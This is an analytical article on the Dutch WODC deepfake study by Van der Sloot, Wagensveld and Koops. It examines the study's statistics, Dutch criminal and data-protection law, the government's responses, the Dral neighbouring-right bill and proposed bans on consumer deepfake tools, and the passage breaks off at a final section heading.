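# Bart van der Sloot on deepfakes, generative AI and the synthetic society

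## Who wrote the Dutch deepfake report, and what evidence did it use?

Bart van der Sloot is a legal scholar at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), part of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In 2021 he and two colleagues, Yvette Wagensveld and Bert-Jaap Koops, completed a study of deepfakes for the WODC, the research and documentation centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security. A deepfake is image, sound or other material made or altered with artificial intelligence that people can hardly tell from the real thing. *Deepfakes* (2021) describes the technology, its uses and the relevant Dutch law, and presents twelve regulatory options to the legislator. Its subtitle is "the legal challenges of a synthetic society", an idea Van der Sloot returned to in his 2024 book *Regulating the Synthetic Society*.

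The commission for the study followed a motion by two members of parliament, Kathalijne Buitenweg and Madeleine van Toorenburg. It also fitted a government agenda on what Dutch politicians call horizontal privacy. Another MP, Koopmans, had distinguished three kinds of privacy in a memorandum. Vertical privacy concerns the state intruding on citizens, diagonal privacy concerns companies intruding on their customers, and horizontal privacy concerns citizens intruding on each other, with a drone, a smartphone or a post on social media. The government answered that it would examine new technologies before they caused harm. The Minister for Legal Protection gave the same reason when he sent the study to parliament. Weerwind (2022) wrote in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* that deepfake technology was developing quickly and becoming available to more and more people, and that the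 cabinet wanted a clearer view of the risks, the law and the possible measures.

The researchers were asked whether present and future unlawful or criminal uses of deepfakes should lead to changes in the law, or whether existing law suffices. The commission singled out criminal law, the rules of civil and criminal procedure, and the Dutch act that implements the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

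Because the study grew out of the horizontal-privacy agenda, van der Sloot and colleagues limited it mainly to deepfakes made by citizens and aimed at individuals or small groups. Their grid of makers and targets (citizen, group, organisation, state) puts fake pornography, extortion, threats and satire at the centre, and a Russian deepfake blaming Ukraine for the downing of flight MH17 at the far edge. They concede that these categories overlap, since states use citizens to spread material and nearly everything travels through companies such as Facebook or TikTok. Van der Sloot told his university's news outlet Univers (*TiU researchers warn The Hague*) that people in The Hague were worried about democracy when the work began, but the legal analysis is mostly about classmates, neighbours and former partners.

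### What counts as a deepfake, and how people make one

There was no agreed definition in 2021. Van der Sloot and colleagues chose a broad one that looks at the result and ignores the technique. Their central case is a video, made with advanced tools, in which an existing person seems to do or say something he or she never did, and in which the viewer can hardly spot the manipulation. Other cases lie nearer to or further from this one depending on six factors:

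- the medium
- the sophistication of the technology
- the extent of the manipulation
- how much the manipulation matters to the message
- whether the person exists
- how far the audience believes it

The definition does not refer to harm or intent, so it covers both a talking Salvador Dalí in a museum and a fake sex video. Some of the experts interviewed for the report objected. Jacquelyn Burkell and Chandell Gosse, two Canadian media scholars, warned that a term covering everything becomes meaningless. Sophie Maddocks, who studies media in the United States, wanted the definition to mention pornographic use explicitly.

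The report names two techniques for making deepfakes, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, and explains the first. Ian Goodfellow introduced it in 2014. It trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise, z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator receives both real and generated images, and for each image x it returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, and pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator scores near 1. After enough rounds on a thousand photographs of Donald Trump, the generator can produce a new photograph of him that copies none of them.

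An autoencoder compresses a face into a short string of numbers and learns to rebuild the face from them. A face-swapping program compresses one person's expression and rebuilds it with another person's features. In 2026 most image and video generators use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. This change has little effect on the legal analysis, because the definition never depended on the technique used.

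The adversarial design explains why the authors expected detection to be difficult. When a detector picks up a flaw, a developer can train the discriminator to look for it, and the generator then learns to avoid it. Early deepfakes hardly blinked, for example, and developers soon fixed that.

### Reading, foreign law and fifteen interviews

Van der Sloot and colleagues call their study exploratory. They list a broad range of possible gaps and remedies but don't claim to examine any of them in depth. They read news reports and web pages as well as scholarly literature, because lawyers had written little on the subject. They then used doctrinal analysis, examining the wording, history, purpose and case law of each legal provision to determine whether it covers deepfakes.

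To compare foreign laws, the researchers ran a quick scan of the internet, found eleven countries with potentially interesting laws or bills, and commissioned reports on the two that had gone furthest. Bo Zhao wrote on China, which had banned the use of deepfakes to make or spread fake news and had ordered providers to screen audio and video. Andrew Roberts wrote on the United States, where legislation was mostly at the state level. Virginia had made it a crime to create and spread sexual deepfakes without consent, while California had instead let the person depicted sue. Texas had criminalised deepfake videos intended to sway an election.

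The fifteen interviews took place in June and early July 2021. Four were with Dutch experts on civil or criminal procedure, who discussed evidence in court. The other eleven were with what the authors call international experts, including Manon den Dunnen, a digital strategist at the Dutch police. Only one interviewee, Hao Li, is listed as a computer scientist; the rest came from law, media studies, management, economics and political science. The authors, who have legal backgrounds, concede that engineers would probably have described the technology differently. This affects how much weight the evidence can bear, because the argument relies mainly on numbers about technology rather than law.

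### The forecast that 90% of content would be manipulated

Van der Sloot and colleagues write in their summary that their interviewees predicted more than 90% of all digital content would be manipulated to some degree in about six years, so by roughly 2027. In the interview records, the number comes from Den Dunnen, who took it from Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes and the Infocalypse*, where Schick reports what experts expect. Only Christopher Whyte, a political scientist, endorsed the estimate, calling it realistic. The interviews contain no measurement to support it.

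Den Dunnen's claim also changed in the summary, where "synthetic" content became content "manipulated to a greater or lesser degree". Tilburg University's press release, *Deepfakes may in time disrupt society*, changed the time frame from six years to five.

The estimate depends heavily on the phrase "to a greater or lesser degree". Whyte found it plausible because phones and programs already come with so many filters. Den Dunnen similarly cites video-calling software that shifts people's eyes so that they seem to look into the camera, and phones that turned the orange sky over the Californian wildfires grey because their software treated the colour as an error. Van der Sloot and colleagues add skin smoothing and sound compression.

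None of this is meant to deceive anyone, and most of it doesn't, but a smoothed face may still mislead a witness who has to identify a suspect, or a dermatologist who makes a diagnosis over video. Whether an alteration misleads depends on what somebody wants to use the picture for, which a count of altered files doesn't measure. The forecast covers both a world in which 90% of photographs have had their colours adjusted, which is more or less the case already, and one in which 90% show events that never happened, which would be a catastrophe for courts and newspapers.

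Two later studies estimated how much online text is machine-written. For *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), Ahrefs, a company that sells search-engine tools, ran an AI-text detector over 900,000 new web pages. About three quarters contained some machine-written text, but only 2.5% contained nothing else, so the estimate depends heavily on whether partly machine-written pages count. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, put the machine-written share of new online articles at around half. The forecast was right about the direction of change, though both studies rely on detectors that make mistakes, and neither covers pictures, sound or private messages.

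### The detectors that find 65%

Van der Sloot and colleagues say the best detection techniques find only about 65% of deepfakes. Den Dunnen gave the same number, referring to experiments and "challenges". It probably comes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from seven universities launched in 2019. Van der Sloot and colleagues write in their chapter on technology that the best accuracy in that contest was 82.56% at first and 65.18% on a set of videos the developers had not seen.

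If that is the source, a distinction was lost in the retelling. Accuracy is the share of all videos, real and fake, that a detector labels correctly, not the share of fakes it catches. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, a coin toss would score about 50%. A detector would score 65% if it caught 65% of the fakes and cleared 65% of the real videos, but also if it caught only 40% of the fakes and cleared 90% of the real ones.

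The interviewees disagreed about the future of detection. Those with a legal background compared it to antivirus software, imperfect but good enough for most purposes. Those with a technical background thought the 65% would never rise much and would more likely fall. They also pointed out that someone can add traces of manipulation to a genuine video so that a detector rejects it.

If 90% of items are manipulated and a detector catches 65% of those, a clean result from the detector is not much help to a judge. Out of 1,000 items, 900 are manipulated, and the detector catches 585 of them and misses 315. Even if it never flags any of the 100 genuine items, it passes 415 items, of which 315, or 76%, are manipulated. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that an item is manipulated only from 90% to 76%.

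But the result is bleak mainly because it assumes that 90% of items are manipulated. If 100 of the 1,000 items were manipulated instead of 900, the same detector would pass 935 items, of which 35, or fewer than 4%, would be manipulated.

Another problem with combining the two numbers is that they describe different things. The 90% includes smoothed skin and compressed sound, while the contest tested whether software could recognise deepfake videos. Den Dunnen herself pointed out that if everything is synthetic, a detector that reacts to anything synthetic will go off all the time, and that no detector can sort by malicious intent. The calculation therefore applies to a world where 90% of items are deepfakes of the kind detectors look for, which nobody in the interviews clearly predicted.

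Newer tests partly support the technical camp. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024 and ran existing detectors on them. The scores of open-source detectors fell by about half compared with older test sets. The best commercial video detector did better, with an accuracy of about 78%, but stayed below the level the researchers expected of human forensic analysts. Detectors can therefore exceed 65%, but they still do worse on unfamiliar material than on familiar material, as they did in the 2019 contest.

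### The 96% that are pornography

The figure about use is the best documented of the three. Van der Sloot and colleagues write that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic and made without consent, citing *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) by Sensity, a company that tracks such material. In the summary, they write "more than 95%" of deepfakes. The interviewees gave similar numbers. Maddocks spoke of estimates up to 93%, and Serena Iacobucci, a behavioural economist, repeated the 96%.

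The percentage comes from a count of videos on the internet in 2019. Such a count misses voices cloned for phone calls, as in the report's example of the head of a British energy company who transferred €220,000 because he believed he was talking to his boss. It also misses face swaps that stay in a school's group chat. The percentage describes public video at a time when making a deepfake took some effort and pornography was the main reason to make one. It is little help in judging fraud, and it doesn't measure how many people have become victims of fraud or deepfake pornography. The Dutch government later objected to the figure as well.

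"Deepfake" in the 96% figure also cannot mean the same thing as "manipulated content" in the 90% forecast. If it did, about 86% of all digital content (96% of 90%) would soon be non-consensual pornography. Van der Sloot and colleagues do distinguish the two at one point, separating small adjustments from deepfakes that substantially misrepresent things. But in their general argument about the danger to society, they place the figures close together, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

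No later count repeats the 2019 survey across every medium, so it is hard to say what the percentage would be now, but sexual use has not faded. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, out of some 4.6 million in total. That is roughly 65%, lower than the 2019 survey's 96%, but it covers a single general-purpose tool, and "sexualised" is a wider category than Sensity's because it includes people in swimwear and people who do not exist. The number of sexualised images is about two hundred times the 14,678 videos in the whole 2019 survey.

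## Does Dutch law have gaps, and did the government agree?

Van der Sloot and colleagues found that in 2021 Dutch law already forbade most harmful uses of deepfakes, and that the main difficulty was enforcing it. They identified only a few harmful deepfakes that the law might not cover, the most important being sexual deepfakes that the maker never shows to anyone.

Criminal law did well because most Dutch offences describe a harm or a deception without specifying the means. Someone who demands €10,000 in bitcoin and attaches a beheading video in which the victim has the face of the recipient's son commits extortion, just as they would by sending a bullet and a photograph of the boy in an envelope. A parent in a divorce case who submits a fake video of the other parent beating their child may be guilty of forgery, and one who spreads it in an Instagram group may be guilty of slander. The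 authors think that even a video in which a man seems to argue that the earth is flat, sent to his downstairs neighbour, could amount to criminal insult if the sender could expect the man to hear of it.

### Why the GDPR comes close to a ban

The GDPR applies to information about identifiable living people, including false information. A deepfake in which the Dutch politician Sigrid Kaag declares war on China is therefore personal data about her.

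Anyone who makes such a deepfake needs a lawful basis. Between citizens, this is usually consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the person shown. The maker must get consent beforehand and be able to prove it, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A legitimate interest might justify a harmless satirical video of a politician. Because the interests of third parties also count, the authors consider whether the pleasure of a million viewers could tip the balance, but they expect no judge to accept that argument for pornography. Stricter rules apply to data about someone's sex life, so the maker of a sexual deepfake would nearly always need explicit consent.

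The maker also has to inform the person shown. If he took the photographs himself, he must tell her before he spreads the deepfake, even if they have lost touch. If he found them online, he must tell her within a month, or by the time he sends the deepfake to others if that is sooner. The exception for disproportionate effort rarely applies, since most deepfakes show only one or a few people.

Purpose limitation is another obstacle, because people may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one, and they rarely photograph a friend on holiday to make a deepfake. Some reuse is compatible, though. If a man turns pictures of a trip with his partner into a video of them walking through Venice, the video's purpose is close to his reason for taking the pictures.

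The most far-reaching obstacle is the rule that personal data must be accurate. Since a deepfake is false by definition, van der Sloot and colleagues suggest that a strict reading would forbid every deepfake covered by the GDPR, perhaps even if the person shown had agreed to it. They argue that accuracy here does not depend on the maker's purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the provision they quote. That provision concerns data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed", and a satirical video can serve its purpose without being true.

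The authors also present the Dutch rules as somewhat stricter than they are. They write that the Dutch act implementing the GDPR makes exceptions only for journalism, but article 43 of that act, which they reprint, also covers academic, artistic and literary expression. Artists therefore have more freedom than the authors suggest, although this would hardly help someone who makes pornography of an acquaintance.

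### A sexual deepfake of a former partner

These rules matter only if the GDPR applies, and often it doesn't. For example, a man might make a sexual deepfake of his former partner, keep it on his computer, tell friends about it and perhaps one day publish it. In 2021, her protection depended on which of these things he had done.

As long as the man only makes the video and keeps it to himself, he commits no crime on the authors' reading of the Criminal Code. The GDPR probably doesn't apply either, because its household exemption excludes purely private use of data. The EU's Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused to apply it to a woman who wrote about her colleagues on a personal web page, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In *Ryneš*, it refused to apply the exemption to a homeowner whose security camera also filmed public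 space. On a strict reading of *Ryneš*, the GDPR would protect the former partner if the man took her pictures from the internet, but not if he used photographs from their time together, even though the harm to her is the same.

Telling friends that the video exists changes little, since nobody else has seen it. If he pretends it is real, he may be guilty of slander. If he shows it to a single friend, he commits a crime under article 139h of the Criminal Code, the provision on revenge pornography, because disclosure to one person counts as publication. The GDPR has a higher threshold. Its household exemption probably covers showing a deepfake to housemates. It is doubtful whether the exemption covers sharing one in a group chat, and it does not cover posting one publicly.

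She can do little just because he might publish the video. If he uses it to extract money or data from her, he commits blackmail. If he uses it to make her do something else, he may be guilty of coercion. If he makes no threat, she has to wait. Van der Sloot and colleagues object that the household exemption prevents the authorities from dealing with such problems at the source.

Once he publishes the video, she can rely on article 139h, defamation law, the GDPR, general tort law and the portrait right, which lets people oppose publication of their likeness if they have a reasonable interest in doing so. By then, however, other people may have copied the video.

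### The ministers saw no gap

Weerwind and the Minister of Justice and Security, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, responded to the report in a letter to parliament on 16 June 2023. An annex addresses each of the twelve options. The ministers agreed that the law was well equipped and that enforcing it was complex. They saw no need for new Dutch legislation in any of the first nine options.

Option 1 was to hold a debate on whether making or possessing "intrinsically" wrong deepfakes should be a crime. It rested on the authors' reading of article 139h, which since 2020 had also made it an offence to create a sexual image of a person intentionally and unlawfully. They admitted that these words could cover a deepfake, and according to the explanatory memorandum, the place and the means did not matter. But all the examples in the legislative history involved someone using a camera. The legislature had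 also modelled the offence on the ban on secret filming and put it among the offences against public order rather than the sexual offences. The authors concluded that this part of the article protected people against covert recording in physical space.

They left it to politicians to decide whether the law should go further, but advised restraint. Dutch law punished the possession of child and animal pornography, but not of beheading videos or *Mein Kampf*.

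The ministers replied that article 139h already covered making a sexual deepfake, relying on the same sentence about place and means. They added that, according to the legislative history, people should be able to decide for themselves whether sexual images of them are made at all. They also cited a judgment of 4 March 2021 in which the district court in The Hague convicted a defendant of making a sexual deepfake. They therefore saw no reason to follow Virginia, where the law covers sexual images however they are made.

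The judgment is the ministers' best argument, because a court had accepted the broader reading eight months before the report's date. But one district court does not bind the others, and neither does the opinion of two ministers. A few words modelled on Virginia's law would have removed the doubt. The ministers also left the wider part of option 1 largely unanswered. The authors had asked about all degrading deepfakes, including a fake beheading made for private amusement, but article 139h covers only sexual images.

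Option 2 concerned identity fraud. Article 231a of the Criminal Code punishes people who forge biometric data, such as a face or a voice, for use where somebody's identity is being established. Article 231b punishes the harmful misuse of other identifying data, such as names and account numbers, but explicitly excludes biometric data. Neither article covers most deepfakes. They use a face or a voice, so article 231b doesn't apply unless the maker adds other identifying data, such as a name, and they are seldom used to fool an identity check, so article 231a doesn't apply either. The authors suggested deleting the exclusion from article 231b, or limiting it to cases that article 231a already covers. This would create a general offence of misusing someone's face or voice whenever harm could result.

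The ministers declined the proposal because prosecutors could already use fraud, defamation and many other offences. That reason doesn't fully address the proposal, which was aimed mainly at deepfakes that are unlawful in civil law but fit no specific offence. However, there can't be many such deepfakes if a video about the flat earth may already count as criminal insult. The authors themselves doubted that the gap left victims without protection.

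Option 5 was to reconsider the household exemption. It dates from a 1995 directive, which gave private letters and address books as examples. In 2013, the working party of European data protection authorities discussed bringing purely private processing partly under the GDPR, but preferred to keep the exemption and define it better. The EU legislature did not take up either idea. Van der Sloot and colleagues raised the matter again because deepfakes shared by pupils in a closed school group, or by neighbours in a group chat, still seemed to fall outside the GDPR.

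The ministers gave several reasons to leave the exemption unchanged. They wrote that the worst harm comes from spreading deepfakes outside the private sphere, and that making a sexual deepfake was already a crime. A narrower exemption would extend the law into people's private lives far beyond deepfakes and require enforcement inside people's homes. The Netherlands also cannot amend the GDPR on its own, and the European Commission had no plans to propose changes. The argument about private life is strong, since a rule broad enough to cover the man in the example could also cover anyone who edits a family photograph. For sexual deepfakes that stay private, however, the answer to option 5 depends on the answer to option 1. If a higher court adopted the authors' narrow reading of the offence, neither the Criminal Code nor, in most cases, the GDPR would apply.

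### Fake evidence in court

Option 9 was about whether courts need new rules or policies against fake evidence. In Dutch civil cases, a party who relies on a fact generally has to prove it if the other side disputes it, and in criminal cases the prosecution has to prove the charge. Formally, nobody has to prove that a video is false, but in practice the person it harms must give the judge a reason to doubt it. The authors found that lawyers knew little about deepfakes, had hardly any procedures for them and tended to think they were easy to recognise. They suggested protocols under which lawyers, prosecutors and judges would check whether evidence is authentic, as the national police already did. The ministers replied that the parties can raise doubts and that the judge can consult experts, such as those at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They also wrote that there were no signs that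 anyone had used a deepfake as evidence in a Dutch case, which is not very reassuring, because a fake would go unnoticed if nobody checked the evidence.

### The other options

The ministers answered the remaining options on substantive law more briefly.

| Option | Should there be new rules on... | The ministers' reply in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the privacy of the dead? | Too early. Defamation law already covers the dead, and relatives can use the portrait right. |
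| 4 | people wholly invented by AI? | The EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, would require providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and makers to disclose deepfakes. |
| 6 | statements about public figures? | No. Existing law protects them too, but they must tolerate more criticism than other people. |
| 7 | evident falsehoods? | No. A ban on information merely because it is false is hard to reconcile with free expression. Better to show where disinformation comes from and how it spreads. |
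| 8 | misinformation that influences elections? | No. Article 127 of the Criminal Code, defamation and civil law are enough. |

Article 127 covers less than the government's reply on elections suggests. It covers tricks that make a vote invalid or send it to a candidate the voter did not intend. It would therefore apply to a deepfake that gives false voting instructions, but not to a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, because voters who believe the video still cast valid votes for the people they mean to choose. The candidate would have to rely on defamation or civil law, probably after the election.

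### Article 254ba and the government's view in 2026

In July 2024, an act reforming the law on sexual offences moved the offence in article 139h to article 254ba. The move weakens one of the authors' arguments for a narrow reading, because the offence is now grouped with the sexual offences rather than placed beside the ban on secret filming.

The government still holds that the Criminal Code is adequate. On 15 April 2026, David van Weel, the Minister of Justice and Security, answered written questions from members of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). He wrote that article 254ba, together with article 252 on child sexual abuse material, gives prosecutors enough scope to act against people who generate, possess or spread sexual deepfakes without consent. On this view, the man in the example commits a crime as soon as he makes the video.

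### A right over deepfakes of oneself

Rosemarijn Dral, then an MP for the liberal party VVD, thought existing law was not enough. Dral's bill, *Wet naburig recht deepfakes van personen*, would give everyone a neighbouring right over deepfakes of themselves. Neighbouring rights are related to copyright, and performers, for example, use them to control recordings of their work. Under the bill, which became public on 30 October 2025, nobody could make, copy, sell or publish a deepfake of a person without that person's written consent. Even after consenting, people could oppose a deepfake that might damage their honour or name. After death, the right would pass to someone named in a will or otherwise to close relatives, and would last for up to seventy years.

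In *Memorie van toelichting*, the explanatory memorandum to the bill, Dral argued that the existing protection is unclear and scattered. She pointed out that the portrait right doesn't cover cloned voices, citing an article by the legal scholar Etienne Valk, and that the GDPR doesn't protect the dead. The AI Act requires makers to be open about deepfakes but doesn't settle which ones they may make. Performers can invoke a neighbouring right, but only when they perform a literary, scientific or artistic work, and an Amsterdam court had held that stock phrases from recorded traffic reports don't qualify. Tort law is vague and requires proof of damage. Dral also cited the 90% forecast from the Tilburg report.

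The bill would go further than the options in the report. Dral wrote that people would not be allowed to make deepfakes of others, sexual or not, even for their own use. Satire would remain lawful if the maker disclosed that it was a deepfake. Deliberate infringement would be a crime. The bill would therefore answer the question behind option 1 by banning nearly all deepfakes made without consent, and it would cover private use without any change to the GDPR.

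Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, is the bill's most detailed critic. In *Een naburig deepfake-recht. Echt?* (2026), he objected that the bill presents a privacy claim as intellectual property. The Dutch Supreme Court bases the portrait right on privacy, so judges have to weigh it against freedom of expression. The bill would instead create an exclusive right that people can license for money. Hugenholtz also thought most of the supposed gaps were small. The portrait right clearly covers deepfake images and can cover a lookalike. A cloned voice is not a portrait, but a Dutch court has held that a voice is personal data, so the GDPR applies.

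If Hugenholtz is right, the clearest gap in Dutch law is that neither the portrait right nor the GDPR covers the cloned voice of a dead person. This matters to singers' families and record companies, but it is a narrow basis for giving everybody a right. Hugenholtz (2026) conceded in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* that there may be good reasons to protect performers better, but argued that the Dutch bill and a similar Danish one encourage deepfakes as a lucrative way to exploit a person's likeness.

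Dral had tried to limit trade in the right. People could not sell it outright, except to the producer of a film or sound recording for which they had agreed to a deepfake, and creditors could not seize it. But people could still license it, and Hugenholtz objects to that.

The bill would also do little for most victims. Hugenholtz cites Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online abuse, which told the public consultation that people use deepfake pornography for revenge, extortion and bullying. A woman whose former partner does this has no use for a licence fee, and she can already sue him on several grounds. Dral wrote that sexual deepfakes mainly call for quick enforcement and proper supervision, yet her bill would leave enforcement largely to the holders of the new right.

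Dral lost her seat in the election of October 2025. The consultation went ahead and closed on 31 December. According to Hugenholtz, the responses were mostly critical. The coalition agreement of January 2026 mentions deepfakes but not the bill, which was still a proposal when Hugenholtz wrote about it again in June. Another MP needs to take it over for it to get any further.

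## Would banning consumer deepfake tools or checking content in advance work?

Van der Sloot and colleagues doubt that anyone can enforce Dutch law against the number of deepfakes they expect, even if it already forbids most harmful ones. They consider enforcement by far the biggest problem. Four earlier studies for the WODC, on subjects such as facial recognition and hobby drones, reached much the same conclusion. Van der Sloot co-wrote all four, so they are weaker support than independent studies would be.

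Dutch law regulates deepfakes almost entirely after they are made. Anyone may obtain the software and make a video, and a court considers whether the video was lawful only if somebody complains. By then the harm is done, and a lawsuit can draw even more attention to the video. The authors expect prosecutors to spend their time on a few extreme cases, while people get used to the rest.

A victim may not know that the video exists. If she finds it, she may not know who put it online. A former partner is an obvious suspect, but a hacker could have taken the video from his computer or hers. The platform may refuse to name the uploader without a court order, so she may need one lawsuit to identify him, a second against him, a third to have the video removed and more for the copies. Except in cases such as fake pornography, she can expect a few hundred euros in damages.

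Platform moderators cannot tell from a sexual video whether the people in it agreed to its publication, and platforms earn advertising money from controversial videos. The Data Protection Authority concentrates on governments and large companies and hardly deals with disputes between citizens. Politicians often suggest giving it more staff and powers, but the authors don't consider that realistic, because nearly every organisation and citizen has started to process personal data since the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995. No regulator could check all of it, and the authors would not want one that could, because it would have to watch people's daily lives.

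That is a good argument against checking everything, but a somewhat larger regulator might still achieve something against a few large websites.

### How long the MrDeepFakes case took

MrDeepFakes was a website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The Dutch prosecution service began investigating after the newspaper AD found some 80 Dutch celebrities and members of parliament on the site, according to Dutch News' *Dutch politicians demand extradition of Canadian deepfake boss* (2025). By 13 August 2025 the site was offline and the police had identified a 73-year-old suspect, as NL Times reported in *Dutchman, 73, suspected of making deepfake porn of Dutch celebs, MPs* (2025).

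Prosecutors decided to prosecute him only in September 2026, thirteen months later. Dagblad010's *OM vervolgt 74-jarige Nederlander voor deepfake seksvideo's* (2026) mentions more than twenty reports to the police and over a year of investigation. A case with dozens of victims may well take longer than a case with one, so thirteen months is not a typical delay. But these victims also had unusual advantages. They were well known, a newspaper had found the videos, and the suspect lived in the Netherlands. The woman in the earlier example would have to find the videos herself.

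Such prosecutions are also rare. The television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma made a documentary in 2022 about a sexual deepfake of herself and went to the police. The decision to prosecute a suspect became known in July 2023. Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans (2023), in *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes*, call it the first prosecution under article 139h for this kind of fake pornography. That seems to conflict with the March 2021 conviction that the ministers cited, but either way there had been very few prosecutions.

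Closing websites is quicker, but other sites stay online. On 14 September 2026 the New York district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of twelve sites with sexual images of 1,200 people, as Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*. Ten days later another large platform still carried hundreds of AI videos of famous Dutch people, according to a summary of an AD article in Drimble's *Grote slag tegen deepfake-maffia* (2026). Offlimits asked the Data Protection Authority and the consumer and market regulator, ACM, to step in, which a regulator could do without inspecting everybody's videos.

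### The argument for keeping the tools from citizens

Option 10 asks the legislator to examine a ban on making, offering, downloading or using deepfake technology. Van der Sloot and colleagues call this a serious option, at least for citizens, and give seven reasons:

1. Deepfakes are becoming so good that people will be unable to tell them from real material.
2. Detection software will probably never catch more than 65% of them, and even then it gives only a probability.
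3. Within a few years every citizen in the West will have access to the technology.
4. Deepfakes contribute to a "post-truth" era, in which more than 90% of digital content will be manipulated within six years.
5. The great dangers, to journalism, the courts, democracy and the safety of women, come from this mass use and the amount of fake material it produces.
6. The technology is valuable in certain professional settings and hardly at all in the hands of citizens.
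7. About 96% of what citizens do with it is making pornography of others without their consent, and some of the rest is fraud or defamation.

Banning citizens from using deepfake tools would prevent a great deal of harm, but they would lose one means of satire and amusement. The police, film companies and shops could still use the technology where legislators thought this desirable.

This rests on a view of technology that the authors contrast with the slogan that guns don't kill people. A kitchen knife can kill, but its design suits it to cutting vegetables, and nearly everyone uses it for that. A firearm is designed to wound or kill, so European countries restrict who may have one. The authors don't conclude that deepfake software is bad in itself, but they think legislators should consider how it is actually used when deciding who gets it.

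The sixth and seventh reasons matter most because they make the ban seem to do little harm, but both are doubtful. The authors' own examples of private use include a grandmother who has lost her voice and speaks through a deepfake, and a video call with relatives abroad in which software translates the words and adjusts the lips. A ban for citizens would prevent more than satire if it covered these uses.

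The seventh reason uses a survey of internet videos as evidence of what citizens do. Suppose 1,000 people use a face-swapping app. Of these, 48 each put a pornographic video online, and the other 952 each make a joke video for their friends. Only two of the joke videos reach the public internet. A survey would find 50 videos, 96% of them pornographic, although fewer than 5% of the users had made pornography. The real proportions are unknown, and the harm done by the 48 could still justify a ban. But the 96% figure doesn't show that most people who would lose the technology were misusing it.

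### Who would have to obey, and what the ban would cover

Most developers are outside the Netherlands, many of them in the United States, so a Dutch ban on development would stop almost nobody. The authors expect a European ban to achieve little more.

They find it more natural to direct a ban at suppliers, such as app stores. The legislator would then have to decide whether the ban covered every website that offers the software, and whether it covered apps in which deepfakes are one function among many. It would also have to decide how to deal with freely available software and foreign services that Dutch users can reach. The question of apps with many functions has become harder since 2021, because general-purpose chatbots such as Grok can now make sexualised images of people.

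Internet access providers could block the sites. The Netherlands has seldom used this method, and the authors' two examples are child sexual abuse material and The Pirate Bay, a site for illegal downloads. They concede that deepfake software is not comparable in seriousness to child sexual abuse material. They also expected hundreds of suppliers of deepfake tools, whereas The Pirate Bay was one site. They would still consider blocking because of the 96% figure.

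The last possibility is to forbid people to download, possess or use the software. The authors expect this to work least well. Someone who finds an app in an official store will assume it is legal, and some interviewees thought a ban would make the software more exciting.

The legislator would also have to define what it was banning. A law written in 2021 against generative adversarial networks would not cover today's diffusion models. If the law covered every technique that can produce a convincing fake, it would cover Photoshop. The legislator could instead define the banned result, but would then have to decide whether sound, text and satellite signals count, how large a manipulation must be, and whether the maker's intention matters. Even a good definition of a forbidden video wouldn't determine which software to ban, since the same program can also make lawful videos.

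### Checks before publication, and public information

Option 11 would leave the software legal but require content made with it to be checked in advance. It has three forms, depending on who does the checking.

Platforms could agree on common penalties, such as a three-month suspension for a harmless deepfake and a one-year suspension for a harmful one. The law could also require them to run detection software on whatever users upload. Such software will miss some deepfakes and block some genuine videos. It gives only a probability that a video is fake, so either the legislator or the platform has to decide how high that probability must be before the video is blocked. Human review would reduce the mistakes but cost a lot, though the authors point out that Google also had to pay for handling requests to be forgotten.

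In the second form, citizens would submit a deepfake to the Data Protection Authority before spreading it. The authors can hardly imagine this working. The regulator has neither the staff nor the wish to examine every deepfake, and people who make pornography of an acquaintance already know that it is forbidden. The regulator would also have to find published deepfakes that nobody had submitted. If it didn't, people would soon stop submitting theirs.

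In the third form, the maker would carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. If the risk was high, the maker would have to ask the regulator for advice. Few citizens would do this for a joke video, but the authors see an advantage in that, because the missing assessment would itself be a breach and a court or the regulator would no longer have to weigh privacy against free expression in every case.

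One of the authors' examples of satire is a video in a neighbourhood chat that shows an unfriendly neighbour flying on a broomstick. If she complained today, and the GDPR applied, the regulator would have to decide whether the video was lawful. Under the new duty, it would only have to ask for the assessment. That is much easier to enforce, but it would also punish people whose videos were lawful except that they hadn't done the assessment. It also wouldn't help the woman whose former partner keeps a sexual deepfake to himself, because the GDPR's household exemption would usually cover him.

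All three forms also have trouble with consent. A couple may make a fake pornographic video of themselves, and one of them may publish it after they separate. The file does not change, so software cannot detect whether both people consented to publication, and an outsider would have to investigate what the two had agreed.

Option 12 was a public information campaign. It would tell young men in particular that making and spreading pornography of others without consent is unacceptable and unlawful. Prosecutors might at the same time bring a few extreme cases to court and publicize them. The campaign would also warn people against relying on a single source when a message is sensational or asks for money. Victims could get information and help from a national contact point. Some interviewees worried that this would leave victims to solve a general problem by themselves, since most women cannot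 afford long lawsuits.

### Why the government refused the ban

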